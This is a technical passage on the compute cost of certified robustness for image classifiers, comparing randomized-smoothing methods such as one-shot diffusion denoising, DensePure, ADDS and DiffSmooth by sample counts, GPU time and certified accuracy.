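Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 samples on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet. The only reason they give is that they were following Cohen and colleagues, who used 100,000 on both. They probably used fewer on ImageNet to save compute. On their hardware, a CIFAR-10 certificate with 100,000 samples took about 2 minutes, while an ImageNet certificate with 10,000 took almost 8 on the batch reading of their timing. At that rate, an ImageNet certificate with 100,000 samples would have taken 78 minutes, and the full evaluation of 3,000 certificates would have risen from about 390 GPU-hours to 3,900. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set at three noise levels took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

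Cohen and colleagues could use 100,000 samples because their base classifier was a single ResNet-50, which processed them in 110 seconds. Some later work without a denoiser also uses 10,000. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, certifies a noise-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with that many samples and uses the same number on CIFAR-10. I think 10,000 is a sensible default for DDS, because ten times the compute would add only 2–4% to the radius of an image with 90% or 99% of the votes and would noticeably help only images close to the ceiling.

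### The cost of a label without a radius

PREDICT's coin-flip test needs far fewer samples. If all $N$ votes agree, the test's p-value is the probability that $N$ fair coin flips all match, $2 \times 0.5^N$, which first falls below 0.001 at $N = 11$. At this failure probability, PREDICT would abstain on every image if it used only 10 samples, the number in Carlini and colleagues' example of a majority vote.

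With 11 samples, PREDICT returns a label only if all the votes match. This happens about 90% of the time for an image with $p_A = 0.99$, but only 15% of the time for one with $p_A = 0.84$, whose true radius is σ. With 100 samples, a split of 67 to 33 is enough, and with 10,000, the top class needs only about 51.7% of the votes cast for the top two.

Cohen and colleagues measured how the number of noise samples affects predictions on ImageNet, using a noise-trained ResNet-50 at σ = 0.25. PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 68% and then 69%, because the smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at 100 samples. The time per prediction rose from 0.15 seconds with 100 samples to 15 seconds with 10,000.

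The natural baseline for DDS is a single run of the same classifier on the original image. That classifier, BEiT-large at 512×512, does about a quarter of the arithmetic in a DDS sample, so the single run takes roughly 11 milliseconds of A100 time.

| Procedure | Noise samples | GPU time | Cost relative to one ordinary classification | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | none | 11 ms | 1 | A label with no guarantee |
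| PREDICT, smallest usable run | 11 | 0.5 s | about 45 | The smoothed classifier's label if all votes agree, otherwise nothing |
| PREDICT | 100 | 4.7 s | about 410 | The smoothed classifier's label, with fewer abstentions |
| CERTIFY | 10,000 | 7.8 min | about 41,000 | A label and a radius of up to 3.2σ |

Labeling a million images with 100 samples each would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, compared with about 3 for ordinary classification. The ratio is larger for a small classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' timings with ResNet-50, one DDS sample took about 50 times as long as a classifier pass, so a 100-sample prediction takes about 5,000 times as long as an ordinary one.

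PREDICT's guarantee covers only agreement with the ideal majority vote. The label can still be wrong, and the user doesn't learn how much this image could change without changing the label. The only information about robustness is the certified accuracy measured on a test set, which is an average over its images.

CERTIFY returns a radius for the individual image, which is useful even if the image has already been attacked. If an attacker changed the image by less than that radius, the smoothed classifier gives the original the same label. CERTIFY takes 100 times the compute of a 100-sample prediction, so it is worth using only if someone will act on the radius, for instance by sending images with a small radius to a human reviewer. Otherwise, it makes more sense to certify a test set once and run PREDICT afterwards.

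### Stopping early at a preset radius

A fixed sample size wastes compute on easy images. To certify a radius of σ, CERTIFY needs a lower bound of 84.1% on $p_A$, and an image with 99 of its first 100 votes for the top class already has a higher bound than that. Methods that stop early have to divide the failure probability among their checks of the votes. Recomputing the bound after every batch without this correction, and stopping once it is high enough, is invalid because each check is another chance for the bound to be too high by luck.

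The methods below accept any base classifier, so they should work with DDS unchanged, but no one appears to have published how much compute they save with a diffusion denoiser. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, with experiments that include denoised smoothing but predate DDS.

Horváth and colleagues' method tests one radius, chosen in advance, in stages of increasing size. With four stages, each is allotted a quarter of the allowed failure probability. If the votes in one stage are not enough to certify the radius, the method moves to the next. They report that this cuts the average certification time by a factor of up to 55. They developed the method to make ensembles practical, since an ensemble of 3 to 10 classifiers multiplies the computation for every noise sample.

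We can roughly estimate how much compute staging would save from the published DDS results. At σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of images at a radius of 1.0, or 2σ, which means the classifier gives a different label to at most about 2.3% of the noisy copies of each such image. Suppose the user asks only about a radius of 0.5, and the first of four stages has 100 samples. An image passes this stage if at most 4 samples get a different label, which happens about 92% of the time when the underlying rate is 2.3%. About half of all test images would then stop after 100 samples. Even if all the remaining images used 10,000, total compute would fall by about half.

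In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) argues that splitting the failure probability evenly across stages hurts most in the early stages, and that hard images always end in an abstention after the fixed last stage. He replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain $p_A$ simultaneously with probability at least $1-\eta$, so the user can check the interval after every sample and stop at any point.

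He builds these sequences in two ways. The simpler one recomputes the bound each time the number of samples doubles and gives the $k$-th check a failure probability of $\eta/(k(k+1))$, so the total never exceeds $\eta$ however long the sampling goes on. The other uses a hypothetical betting game for each candidate value $p$. The odds on the next vote would be fair if $p$ were the true share, and a gambler bets based on the votes seen so far. If $p$ is correct, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\eta$ times the starting amount is at most $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.001$, the method discards $p$ once the wealth reaches 1,000 times the starting amount. The remaining candidates form the current interval. The gambler's bets don't depend on $p$, so one set of bets covers every candidate.

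Voráček compared the betting method with Horváth and colleagues' staged method on CIFAR-10, using a noise-trained network at σ = 1. He measured the average number of samples each method needed to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius, then repeated the test with a retrained copy of the network.

| Radius | Staged, first network | Betting, first network | Staged, retrained network | Betting, retrained network |
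|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

The betting method used fewer samples in every case, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7. The large differences between two training runs of the same network suggest that no single speed-up figure will apply to DDS. If DDS on ImageNet needed the same numbers of samples, a decision would take between 25 seconds and about 3 minutes, compared with almost 8 minutes for a full certificate.

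In Voráček's test, the running time fell by a smaller factor than the number of samples. At a radius of 0.5 on the first network, the time fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds, a factor of 2.6, while the number of samples fell by a factor of 3.7. DDS should come closer to the full saving because each sample takes much more compute than the bookkeeping. Early stopping can leave GPU batches partly empty. Voráček avoided this by mixing copies of several undecided images in one batch.

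Even an ideal stopping rule can't reduce the number of samples below a certain minimum. If $p_A$ is exactly at the threshold for a given radius, $N$ votes in a row agree with probability $p_A^N$, and a valid test cannot issue a certificate on a result that luck produces more than 0.1% of the time. The minimum rises steeply with the radius:

| Radius | Threshold for $p_A$ | Fewest samples for any method | DDS time for that number | Unanimous votes the betting method needs |
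|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 84.1% | 40 | 2 s | 55 |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 301 | 14 s | 459 |
| 3σ | 99.87% | 5,114 | 4 min | about 8,900 |
| 4σ | 99.997% | about 218,000 | 2.8 h | about 441,000 |

These counts exclude the small first batch that picks the label. At 1σ, a confidently classified image needs less than 1% of the usual 10,000 samples. At 3σ, an ideal rule could save at most half of the 10,000 samples on an image that certifies, and the betting method saves about a tenth. Early stopping can still save many samples at 3σ on images that clearly fail, because a few votes for other labels soon make a certificate unlikely.

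Testing a single preset radius also gives the user less information than a normal certificate. Papers usually plot certified accuracy against radius, which requires either testing each radius separately or measuring $p_A$ itself. Measuring $p_A$ takes many more samples. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Voráček's betting method needed 47,215 samples on average to narrow the interval for $p_A$ to a width of 0.02.

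### Accepting a slightly smaller radius

Users who don't want to fix the radius in advance can save samples by accepting a small reduction in it. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that chooses the sample size for each image based on the largest reduction the user will accept. The method uses a small first batch to estimate a rough range for $p_A$. It then looks up the smallest sample size that keeps the expected reduction within the user's limit at both ends of that range, using a precomputed table.

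On ImageNet at σ = 1, with a noise-trained model, this cut certification time from 962 to 250 minutes while reducing the radius by at most 0.05. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when the sample size was reduced equally for all images to take the same time.

The method gives more samples to images with a high $p_A$, because their radius is the most sensitive to $N$. In an example with a budget of 50,000 samples per image, it assigns 35,000 to an image with $p_A = 0.51$ and 65,000 to one with $p_A = 0.99$. This limits how much the method can reduce the number of samples for a good classifier. If the original number is 10,000 at σ = 1 and the radius is allowed to shrink by 0.05, an image with 90% of the votes would need about a quarter of the samples, but one with unanimous votes would still need about 8,400.

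Chen and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, also has a statistical flaw. The final count includes the first batch, which has already determined both the label and the sample size, so the stated failure probability doesn't strictly hold. Cohen and colleagues kept the two batches separate for this reason. Excluding the first batch from the final count would fix the problem with little extra computation.

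An even simpler option is to use a small $N$ for every image. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) report that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by only about 20% at the same confidence on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A follow-up, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), refines the formulas that predict this reduction.

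How much this helps DDS depends on the initial number of samples. Cutting 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the radius by 12% for an image whose top class gets 90% of the votes and by 14% for one whose top class gets 99%, in line with the result of Seferis and colleagues. But ImageNet evaluations of DDS already use only 10,000 samples. Cutting those to 1,000 reduces the radius by about 9% and 11% respectively, and cutting them to 100 reduces it by 39% in both cases.

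For DDS, 1,000 samples are a reasonable choice for screening images or comparing design options. A certificate would take 47 seconds, and the 3,000-certificate evaluation would take about 39 GPU-hours. But with 1,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.23 at σ = 0.5 and 2.46 at σ = 1.0, so no image could be certified at radius 3.0, and radius 1.5 would require σ = 1.0.

### Getting a larger radius from the same votes

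Some statistical improvements require no extra passes. The usual radius formula counts all votes for other labels as votes for a single runner-up. If those votes are spread over several labels, a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share $p_B$ gives a larger radius, and can certify an image whose leading label has less than half of the votes. In Voráček's CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

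On ImageNet, the standard way to bound all rival classes at once divides the failure probability by 1,000, the number of classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* introduces a confidence interval that typically behaves as if there were only 3 to 5 classes. The paper reports higher certified accuracy for a noise-trained ResNet-50 with no additional inference. The benefit for DDS should be largest at high noise, where dissenting votes are common, and small near the ceiling, where there are almost none.

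Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound. Because $k$ is a whole number, the standard bound is slightly too conservative, and adding a random draw to the calculation corrects this. For 10,000 unanimous votes, the median radius rises from 3.20σ to 3.23σ. This requires no extra compute but makes little difference to a DDS evaluation.

### Reusing or replacing the samples

Certificates can sometimes carry over from one network to another. According to Voráček's summary, *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) transfers certificates to the original model from an auxiliary network that is faster to certify. In general, if two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of the noisy copies of an image, their values of $p_A$ differ by at most 0.01. Showing that disagreement is rare takes fewer samples than estimating a mid-range $p_A$ to the same precision.

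In DDS, this shortcut would save much only if it avoided denoiser passes, which account for most of the compute. A user who wants to compare several classifiers behind the same denoiser can store the denoised images. At 8 bits per colour value, 10,000 images of 256×256 pixels take up about 2 gigabytes. Certifying another classifier on the stored images then takes only classifier passes, which for a ResNet-50 are about 2% of the running time.

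Other proposals avoid most of the sampling. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a surrogate network to approximate the smoothed classifier and reports nearly 600 times faster certification. However, the surrogate's estimate of $p_A$ has no confidence bound, so a radius calculated from it is not a certificate in the usual sense unless something else bounds the surrogate's error. Training the surrogate for DDS would also require vote counts for many images, and each image takes thousands of denoiser passes.

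Two papers from 2026 also try to reduce the compute needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* tries to remove both the computational burden of sampling and the need to train on noisy images, though DDS already avoids such training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes proxy certificates that take less compute and have marginal guarantees. In statistics, a marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs, whereas a CERTIFY radius has its own failure probability for each image. A marginal guarantee may be enough for comparing models, but it is weaker protection for a user who relies on the label of one particular image.

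## Running the denoiser many times on each noise sample

Basic DDS runs the denoiser once on each noise sample. Denoiser passes take most of the compute on ImageNet, so the compute for a certificate grows almost in proportion to the number of passes per sample. Adding passes with the standard random steps of a diffusion model lowers accuracy unless the user also takes a vote over many denoising runs. DensePure, the main method of this kind, needs 400 denoiser passes per noise sample, or roughly 41 GPU-hours for one ImageNet certificate by the estimate below.

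### Why the full reverse process does worse

At each step, an image generator's network estimates the clean image, which is the same estimate that DDS uses. The generator then averages that estimate with the current image, using weights set by the noise schedule, and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise. This gives a slightly less noisy image for the next step. Running the process from the step that matches σ takes about 145, 259 or 397 network passes at the three usual noise levels.

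Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers do better on blurry one-shot images than on the sharper images produced by running the denoiser many times. They support this with example photographs at σ = 1.0 rather than a table of accuracies.

Their explanation is that at the matching step, the network already has all the information the noisy image contains about the original. Later steps add fresh noise, which can only destroy information. To produce a sharp picture, the denoiser also has to decide what a blurry region shows, which is part of the classifier's job.

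The argument shows a limit on what the best possible classifier could learn from the denoised image, but it doesn't establish which image is easier for a classifier trained on sharp photographs. A multi-step method that restored sharpness without adding noise could therefore still help.

### A sampler that adds no noise

Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the EDM sampler, which Karras and colleagues proposed in 2022. The sampler follows a deterministic path from the noisy image to a clean one in 18 steps. Each step except the last evaluates the network twice, once to make a trial step and once to correct it, so the sampler uses 35 denoiser passes in total. The table shows the percentage of denoised images that two off-the-shelf classifiers labeled correctly, averaged over five runs.

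| Classifier | Denoiser passes | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 1 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | 35 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 1 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 35 | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

The sampler improved accuracy in every case, so multi-step denoising is not harmful in itself, but the gain depends heavily on the classifier. At σ = 0.5, the Wide-ResNet gained 9 percentage points and the ViT gained 1.5. Carlini and colleagues found that the ViT, which was trained on far more images, is more robust to the changes that noising and denoising make to a picture. Switching from the Wide-ResNet to the ViT with a single denoiser pass gains 7.6 points, most of the 9 points that the Wide-ResNet gains from 34 more passes.

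These accuracies are for single noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues did not report certified accuracy with this sampler or test it on ImageNet, where 35 passes would take about 27 times the compute of one-shot DDS, or 3.5 hours of A100 time per certificate. The large classifiers people normally use with DDS on ImageNet resemble the ViT more than the Wide-ResNet, so the ViT's small gain is probably the better guide to how much accuracy the extra passes would add.

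### DensePure, step by step

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the random reverse process and adds a second vote. For each noise sample, it runs the process $K$ times, with $b$ reverse steps per run, and takes a vote over the $K$ results. It uses the same pretrained networks as DDS and needs no training.

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, rescale it and find the matching diffusion step, exactly as in DDS.
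2. Choose $b$ evenly spaced steps between the matching step and zero. With $b = 10$ at σ = 0.5, these are roughly steps 259, 233, 207 and so on down to 26.
3. Run the random reverse process through those steps only, with the noise schedule adjusted for the larger jumps. The output is one denoised image.
4. Return to the same noisy image and repeat step 3 with new random numbers until there are $K$ denoised images.
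5. Classify all $K$ images and take the most common label.

That label counts as one vote in CERTIFY, which repeats the procedure for $N$ noise samples. Voting therefore has two layers, an inner vote among $K$ denoised versions of one noisy image and the usual outer vote among noisy images.

With $b = 1$ the method reduces to one-shot denoising, whose output is a fixed function of the noisy image. Running it $K$ times would produce the same image each time, so the inner vote is useful only when $b$ is at least 2.

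### Sampling possible originals

Xiao and colleagues justify the method by proving what an ideal reverse process would produce. Let $y$ be the noisy image before rescaling and $p(x)$ the density of natural images, which is high for pictures that look like real photographs. Under mild technical conditions, the process started from $y$ returns a random image $x$ with density

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

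This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is larger for realistic images, and the second is larger for images close to $y$. The reverse process therefore samples from the posterior, the distribution over clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it draws more plausible images more often.

One-shot denoising estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The network is trained to minimise squared error, and predicting this average minimises it. The result is blurry because averaging sharp images that differ in detail blurs those details.

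It also explains why random denoising lowers accuracy without a vote. Suppose that, for some noisy image, 60% of the possible originals are dogs and 40% are cats. The best available guess is "dog", which is right 60% of the time. A method that draws one original at random and labels it will answer "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40% of the time. Its chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

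An inner vote recovers the better answer. If two labels are possible and ties are broken at random, the chance that the vote returns the more common label is:

| Inner votes ($K$) | 60% of originals have the label | 80% of originals have the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% |
| 10 | 73% | 98% |
| 40 | 90% | almost 100% |

Ten votes are enough when one label is clearly ahead, but close cases need many more. Voting also amplifies mistakes. If only 40% of the possible originals have the correct label, that label's chance of winning falls from 40% with one vote to 10% with 40 votes.

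DensePure would return the most probable label for every noisy image if it had unlimited votes, an exact reverse process and a perfect classifier of clean images. No other base classifier could have higher average accuracy on noisy images. A classifier trained directly on noisy images is trained to predict the same label in a single pass, so DensePure in effect spends compute on every noise sample to do what the other classifier learns once during training.

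The DensePure paper also analyzes a different procedure, which returns only the most probable original image, and derives the region of inputs that lead to the right label. For a clean image $x_0$ and another image $x_0'$ with a different label, a flat boundary separates the inputs that the procedure maps to $x_0$ from those it maps to $x_0'$. The boundary lies halfway between the two images if they are equally common in the data and moves toward $x_0'$ if $x_0$ is more common. The inputs on the $x_0$ side of all such boundaries form a convex region around $x_0$. The full region for a label is the union of these convex regions over every image with that label, and it can be much larger than any one of them.

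Xiao and colleagues compute their published radii with ordinary randomized smoothing, not from this result, because finding the largest ball inside such a union is typically NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. The single most probable image can also have a different label from the one that holds most of the probability, for instance when one cat picture is the best match but there are many more plausible dog pictures. DensePure's vote follows the majority, so the region's shape helps explain why the approach might work but doesn't describe the method they tested.

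### Why the certificate still holds

DensePure's base classifier is random even for a fixed noisy image, so it can return "dog" on one run and "cat" on the next. The smoothing theorem allows this because it only uses the probability of each label.

The inner vote on a noisy image $y$ returns label A with probability $h(y)$, which is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier but can take any value from 0 to 1 with random denoising. In both cases, $p_A$ is the average of $h$ over the smoothing noise. The Neyman–Pearson argument behind the theorem also covers fractional values, and the worst case is still an $h$ that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The radius is therefore still $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

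Each noise sample needs its own random numbers for denoising, because the confidence bound assumes independent votes. The code that Xiao and colleagues released provides them by continuing one random sequence from batch to batch instead of restarting it.

Each noise sample must also count only once. With $K = 40$ and 10,000 noise samples, the classifier produces 400,000 labels, but every group of 40 comes from the same noisy image. Counting all the labels as independent votes would wrongly raise the largest certifiable radius from 3.20σ to about 4.14σ. DensePure therefore has the same ceiling as DDS. On ImageNet it also scores 0% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25 and at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5.

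The inner vote can increase the radius only by making the outer vote more unanimous, but this can help more than adding noise samples. For an image whose top label wins 90% of the outer votes, 10,000 noise samples give a radius of 1.23σ, and unlimited samples would give only 1.28σ. If the inner vote raised that share to 99%, the radius would be 2.21σ with 10,000 samples.

A system certified with $K = 40$ and $b = 10$ must also use those settings for prediction. A 100-sample PREDICT call then takes 40,000 denoiser passes, or about 25 minutes on an A100, compared with 4.7 seconds for DDS.

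### The cost of a DensePure certificate

Xiao and colleagues used $K = 40$ and $b = 10$ for their main results, so each noise sample takes 40 × 10 = 400 denoiser passes and 40 classifier passes. With $N = 10{,}000$, a certificate takes 4 million denoiser passes and 400,000 classifier passes.

DensePure gives no running times. Its certification script, *eval_certified_densepure.py*, writes the time for each image to an output file but contains no measurements itself. The GPU times below are therefore estimates, based on the earlier figure of 47 milliseconds per DDS sample on an A100. Splitting that figure in proportion to the arithmetic each model performs gives about 36 milliseconds for the denoiser and 11 for BEiT-large.

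| Method | Denoiser passes per noise sample | Classifier passes per noise sample | Estimated A100 time per certificate | Cost relative to DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot DDS | 1 | 1 | 7.8 min | 1 |
| DensePure, $K = 10$, $b = 2$ | 20 | 10 | 2.3 h | about 18 |
| Deterministic sampler | 35 | 1 | 3.5 h | about 27 |
| Full reverse process at σ = 0.5 | 259 | 1 | 26 h | about 200 |
| DensePure, $K = 40$, $b = 10$ | 400 | 40 | 41 h | about 310 |

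The time is of the same order of magnitude on other hardware. Four million denoiser passes would take 61 hours at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured on an A6000, and about 26 hours on the A800 that Lei and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues consider repeated multi-step denoising impractical for this reason, and their method repeats only the classifier pass, which takes much less compute.

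Xiao and colleagues report DensePure's ImageNet results for 500 images at three noise levels. At 41 hours per certificate, the 1,500 certificates would take about 62,000 GPU-hours, or seven years on one A100, and cost $62,000 at $1 per hour. One-shot DDS would need about 195 GPU-hours. The total also suggests that the DDS paper's 1.5 seconds is the time for a batch. If it were the time for one noise sample, the DensePure evaluation would have taken about 2 million GPU-hours, which is hard to believe for a research paper.

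More hardware can shorten the wait considerably because the $K$ denoising runs are independent, and only the $b$ steps within each run have to happen in sequence. The released code performs a complete certification run for each inner vote, using the same 10,000 noisy images with a new seed for the reverse process. It saves the labels and merges the runs at the end. With 40 GPUs, one for each seed, a certificate would take about an hour. Users can also add inner votes later without repeating the earlier ones.

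Once 21 of the 40 inner votes agree, the rest can't change the result. Stopping there would save up to 47% of the passes and leave every label the same, but the program would have to be changed to collect the votes for each noise sample together. A user could also stop earlier, for example if the first five votes agree. This would define a slightly different random base classifier, which would need its own accuracy test, but the smoothing theorem would still cover it.

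### Fewer votes and fewer steps

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of inner votes, $K$, with $b$ fixed at 10. Certified accuracy rose with $K$ and had nearly levelled off at $K = 40$, so they chose that value. The pattern was similar at all three noise levels and on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Taking more steps (a larger $b$) raised certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered it without the vote. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to better image quality. They tentatively explain the loss by the randomness that each step adds, which makes a single denoised image more likely to get the wrong label. This fits the dog-and-cat example, because more steps bring the output closer to a true random draw from the possible originals, and a single draw is a worse guess than the most common label.

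*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from rerunning DensePure on 250 ImageNet images. At σ = 1.0 and radius 0, DensePure certified 57.6% of images with one inner vote and 61.6% with five, while one-shot DDS certified 62.0%. Multi-step denoising therefore needed five votes to roughly match one-shot DDS, which uses far less compute. At this noise level, the first few extra passes mostly make up for the accuracy lost to random denoising, rather than improving on the one-shot result.

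The lower-compute setting in the original paper, $K = 10$ and $b = 2$, cuts denoiser passes per noise sample from 400 to 20. Xiao and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with two convolutional classifiers, a Wide ResNet-50-2 and a ResNet-152, and report better results than one-shot DDS at all three noise levels. This setting is much easier for most users to justify than the main one, although it still takes about 18 times the compute of DDS with BEiT-large.

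Those tests may overstate the method's benefit, because weaker classifiers seem to gain more from extra denoising. In another comparison at σ = 0.25, DensePure raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 76% to 78% with BEiT-large and from 67% to 72% with the Wide ResNet-50-2. At radius 0, the gains were 3 and 8 points, respectively. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test on 100 images, the number used in the released ImageNet script. With so few images, the standard error of each score is about 4 points, so the individual gains are uncertain. But the deterministic sampler shows the same pattern, and in both cases the classifier with more pretraining data benefits less.

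### Guiding the denoiser with the input

DDS and DensePure both use the input once, when they add Gaussian noise to it, and all later steps work from that noisy copy. Shpilevskiy and colleagues' method, Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (ADDS), starts from pure noise and uses the input repeatedly while the diffusion model builds an image, so a certificate has to account for all of these uses together.

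The method does this with differential privacy, a theory developed to limit how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. It applies here because both problems ask how much a random output can change after a small change in the input. One version, Gaussian differential privacy, measures the change with a number $\mu$. Telling apart the outputs for $x$ and $x+\delta$ must be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are $\mu$ apart. If label A has probability $p_A$ on $x$, it then has at least this probability on $x+\delta$:

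$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \mu\right)$$

Adding noise of standard deviation σ to an image gives $\mu = \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$, and the expression becomes the one used to derive the usual smoothing radius. Any other random procedure with the same $\mu$ gets the same certificate, however many steps it has. This also gives a second proof for DensePure, because its denoising and voting use only the noisy copy, and further processing of a private output can't increase $\mu$.

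When a procedure looks at the input several times, the squares of the individual $\mu$ values add up. Looks with noise levels $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ together count as one look with noise σ, where

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Two looks with noise of 1.41, for example, reveal as much as one look with noise of 1.0. Lyu and colleagues used this rule in 2024 to certify a specially designed two-step model, with the noise in each step fixed in advance. In a diffusion model, the noise in each step depends on the image so far, so ADDS adds a privacy filter. The filter sets a total budget of $1/\sigma^2$ at the start, subtracts what each look uses, and blocks any look that would exceed the budget.

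The procedure for one noise sample has 20 evenly spaced steps:

1. Start from an image of pure Gaussian noise at step 999 of 1,000.
2. Run the denoiser to get an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean image. At the beginning this has nothing to do with the input.
3. If there is budget left, move the estimate toward the real input $x$, replacing $\hat{x}$ with $\hat{x} + s(x - \hat{x})$. The guidance scale $s$ is 0.8 or 0.9.
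4. Average the result with the current image, add the step's usual noise and continue from step 2.
5. Once the budget runs out, finish denoising without guidance and classify the result.

The noise that the diffusion model already adds in step 4 hides the exact value of $x$, so each guided step uses only a limited amount of budget. The model learns a different noise level for each pixel, so the filter has to track every pixel separately. The proof then combines the pixels to get the ordinary radius formula, $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$.

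The guidance scale $s$ determines what ADDS gains over DDS. With $s = 1$, the budget would run out at the diffusion step that matches σ, and the image would be statistically the same as the noisy copy in DDS. A guided step uses budget in proportion to $s^2$, so with $s = 0.8$ the process can continue until the noise has fallen to about 0.8σ, assuming the smallest noise level that the model's learned range allows. This gives the denoiser a clearer image, but part of that image comes from the model's own earlier predictions. In Shpilevskiy and colleagues' example, a blurry dog might therefore turn into a detailed cat.

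The comparison on ImageNet used BEiT-large, the same diffusion model as DDS, and 10,000 noise samples. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0, in percent.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot DDS | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, 1 inner vote | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, 5 inner votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| ADDS, 1 inner vote | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
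| ADDS, 5 inner votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| ADDS, one-shot finish | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

The last row replaces the unguided steps with a single one-shot estimate. At σ = 1.0, no multi-step method beat DDS. At the two higher noise levels, ADDS with a one-shot finish gained 6.4 and 4.4 points over DDS, and five inner votes added another 2.0 and 0.8. With 250 images, the standard error of a single score is about 3 points, so the differences among the best three methods are too small to rank them. Most ImageNet evaluations use σ = 1.0 or less, where these results don't justify the extra compute.

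Increasing the number of inner votes from one to five raised certified accuracy for both DensePure and ADDS at every noise level. But the share of images whose leading label was correct, whether or not they could be certified, stayed the same or fell. For DensePure at σ = 1.5, it fell from 58.0% to 55.2%. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that voting strengthens the leading label on easy images but can push hard images toward a wrong one, which is the amplification in the dog-and-cat example. The method abstained anyway on the images where voting produced wrong labels, so these errors did not reduce certified accuracy.

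With one vote, ADDS uses 20 denoiser passes and one classifier pass per noise sample, or about 2 GPU-hours per certificate at the A100 speeds above. The one-shot finish skips the unguided steps, so it needs roughly 11 to 14 passes, based on where the budget should run out, and 1 to 1.5 GPU-hours. It is the better choice of the two because it uses less compute and is more accurate at all three noise levels. Five votes repeat only the unguided steps, for a total of about 50 to 60 passes and 5 to 6 GPU-hours. Shpilevskiy and colleagues also timed the methods on an A100 and note that voting takes more compute.

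The published algorithm sets the starting budget to $1/\sigma$, but the proof requires $1/\sigma^2$, which is smaller whenever σ is above 1. This is probably a misprint, but it needs checking before anyone relies on the method's certificates. If the experiments used $1/\sigma$, the radii at σ = 1.5 and 2.0 would be too large, and those are the noise levels at which ADDS outperforms DDS.

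## Spending extra compute on the classifier and on the choice of noise level

DensePure runs the denoiser repeatedly, and the denoiser already takes most of the time in DDS. Extra compute can instead be used to run the classifier several times on each denoised image, or to sample noise at more than one σ. As published, the methods in this section multiply the compute for an ImageNet certificate by at most 3, compared with about 310 for DensePure's main setting. Two of them also require training, so they lose some of the convenience of off-the-shelf networks.

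### Several classifier passes per denoised image

DiffSmooth, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds noise twice. For each noise sample, it works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image and denoise it with a single denoiser pass, as in DDS.
2. Make $m$ copies of the denoised image and add fresh noise to each, with a standard deviation σ′ no larger than σ.
3. Run the classifier on all $m$ copies and average the confidences it gives to each class.
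4. Count the class with the highest average as one vote.

CERTIFY then uses the votes from $N$ noise samples as before. The second noise, which Zhang and colleagues call local smoothing, is part of a random base classifier, so the usual radius formula still applies. The $m$ copies together count as one vote, as DensePure's inner votes do.

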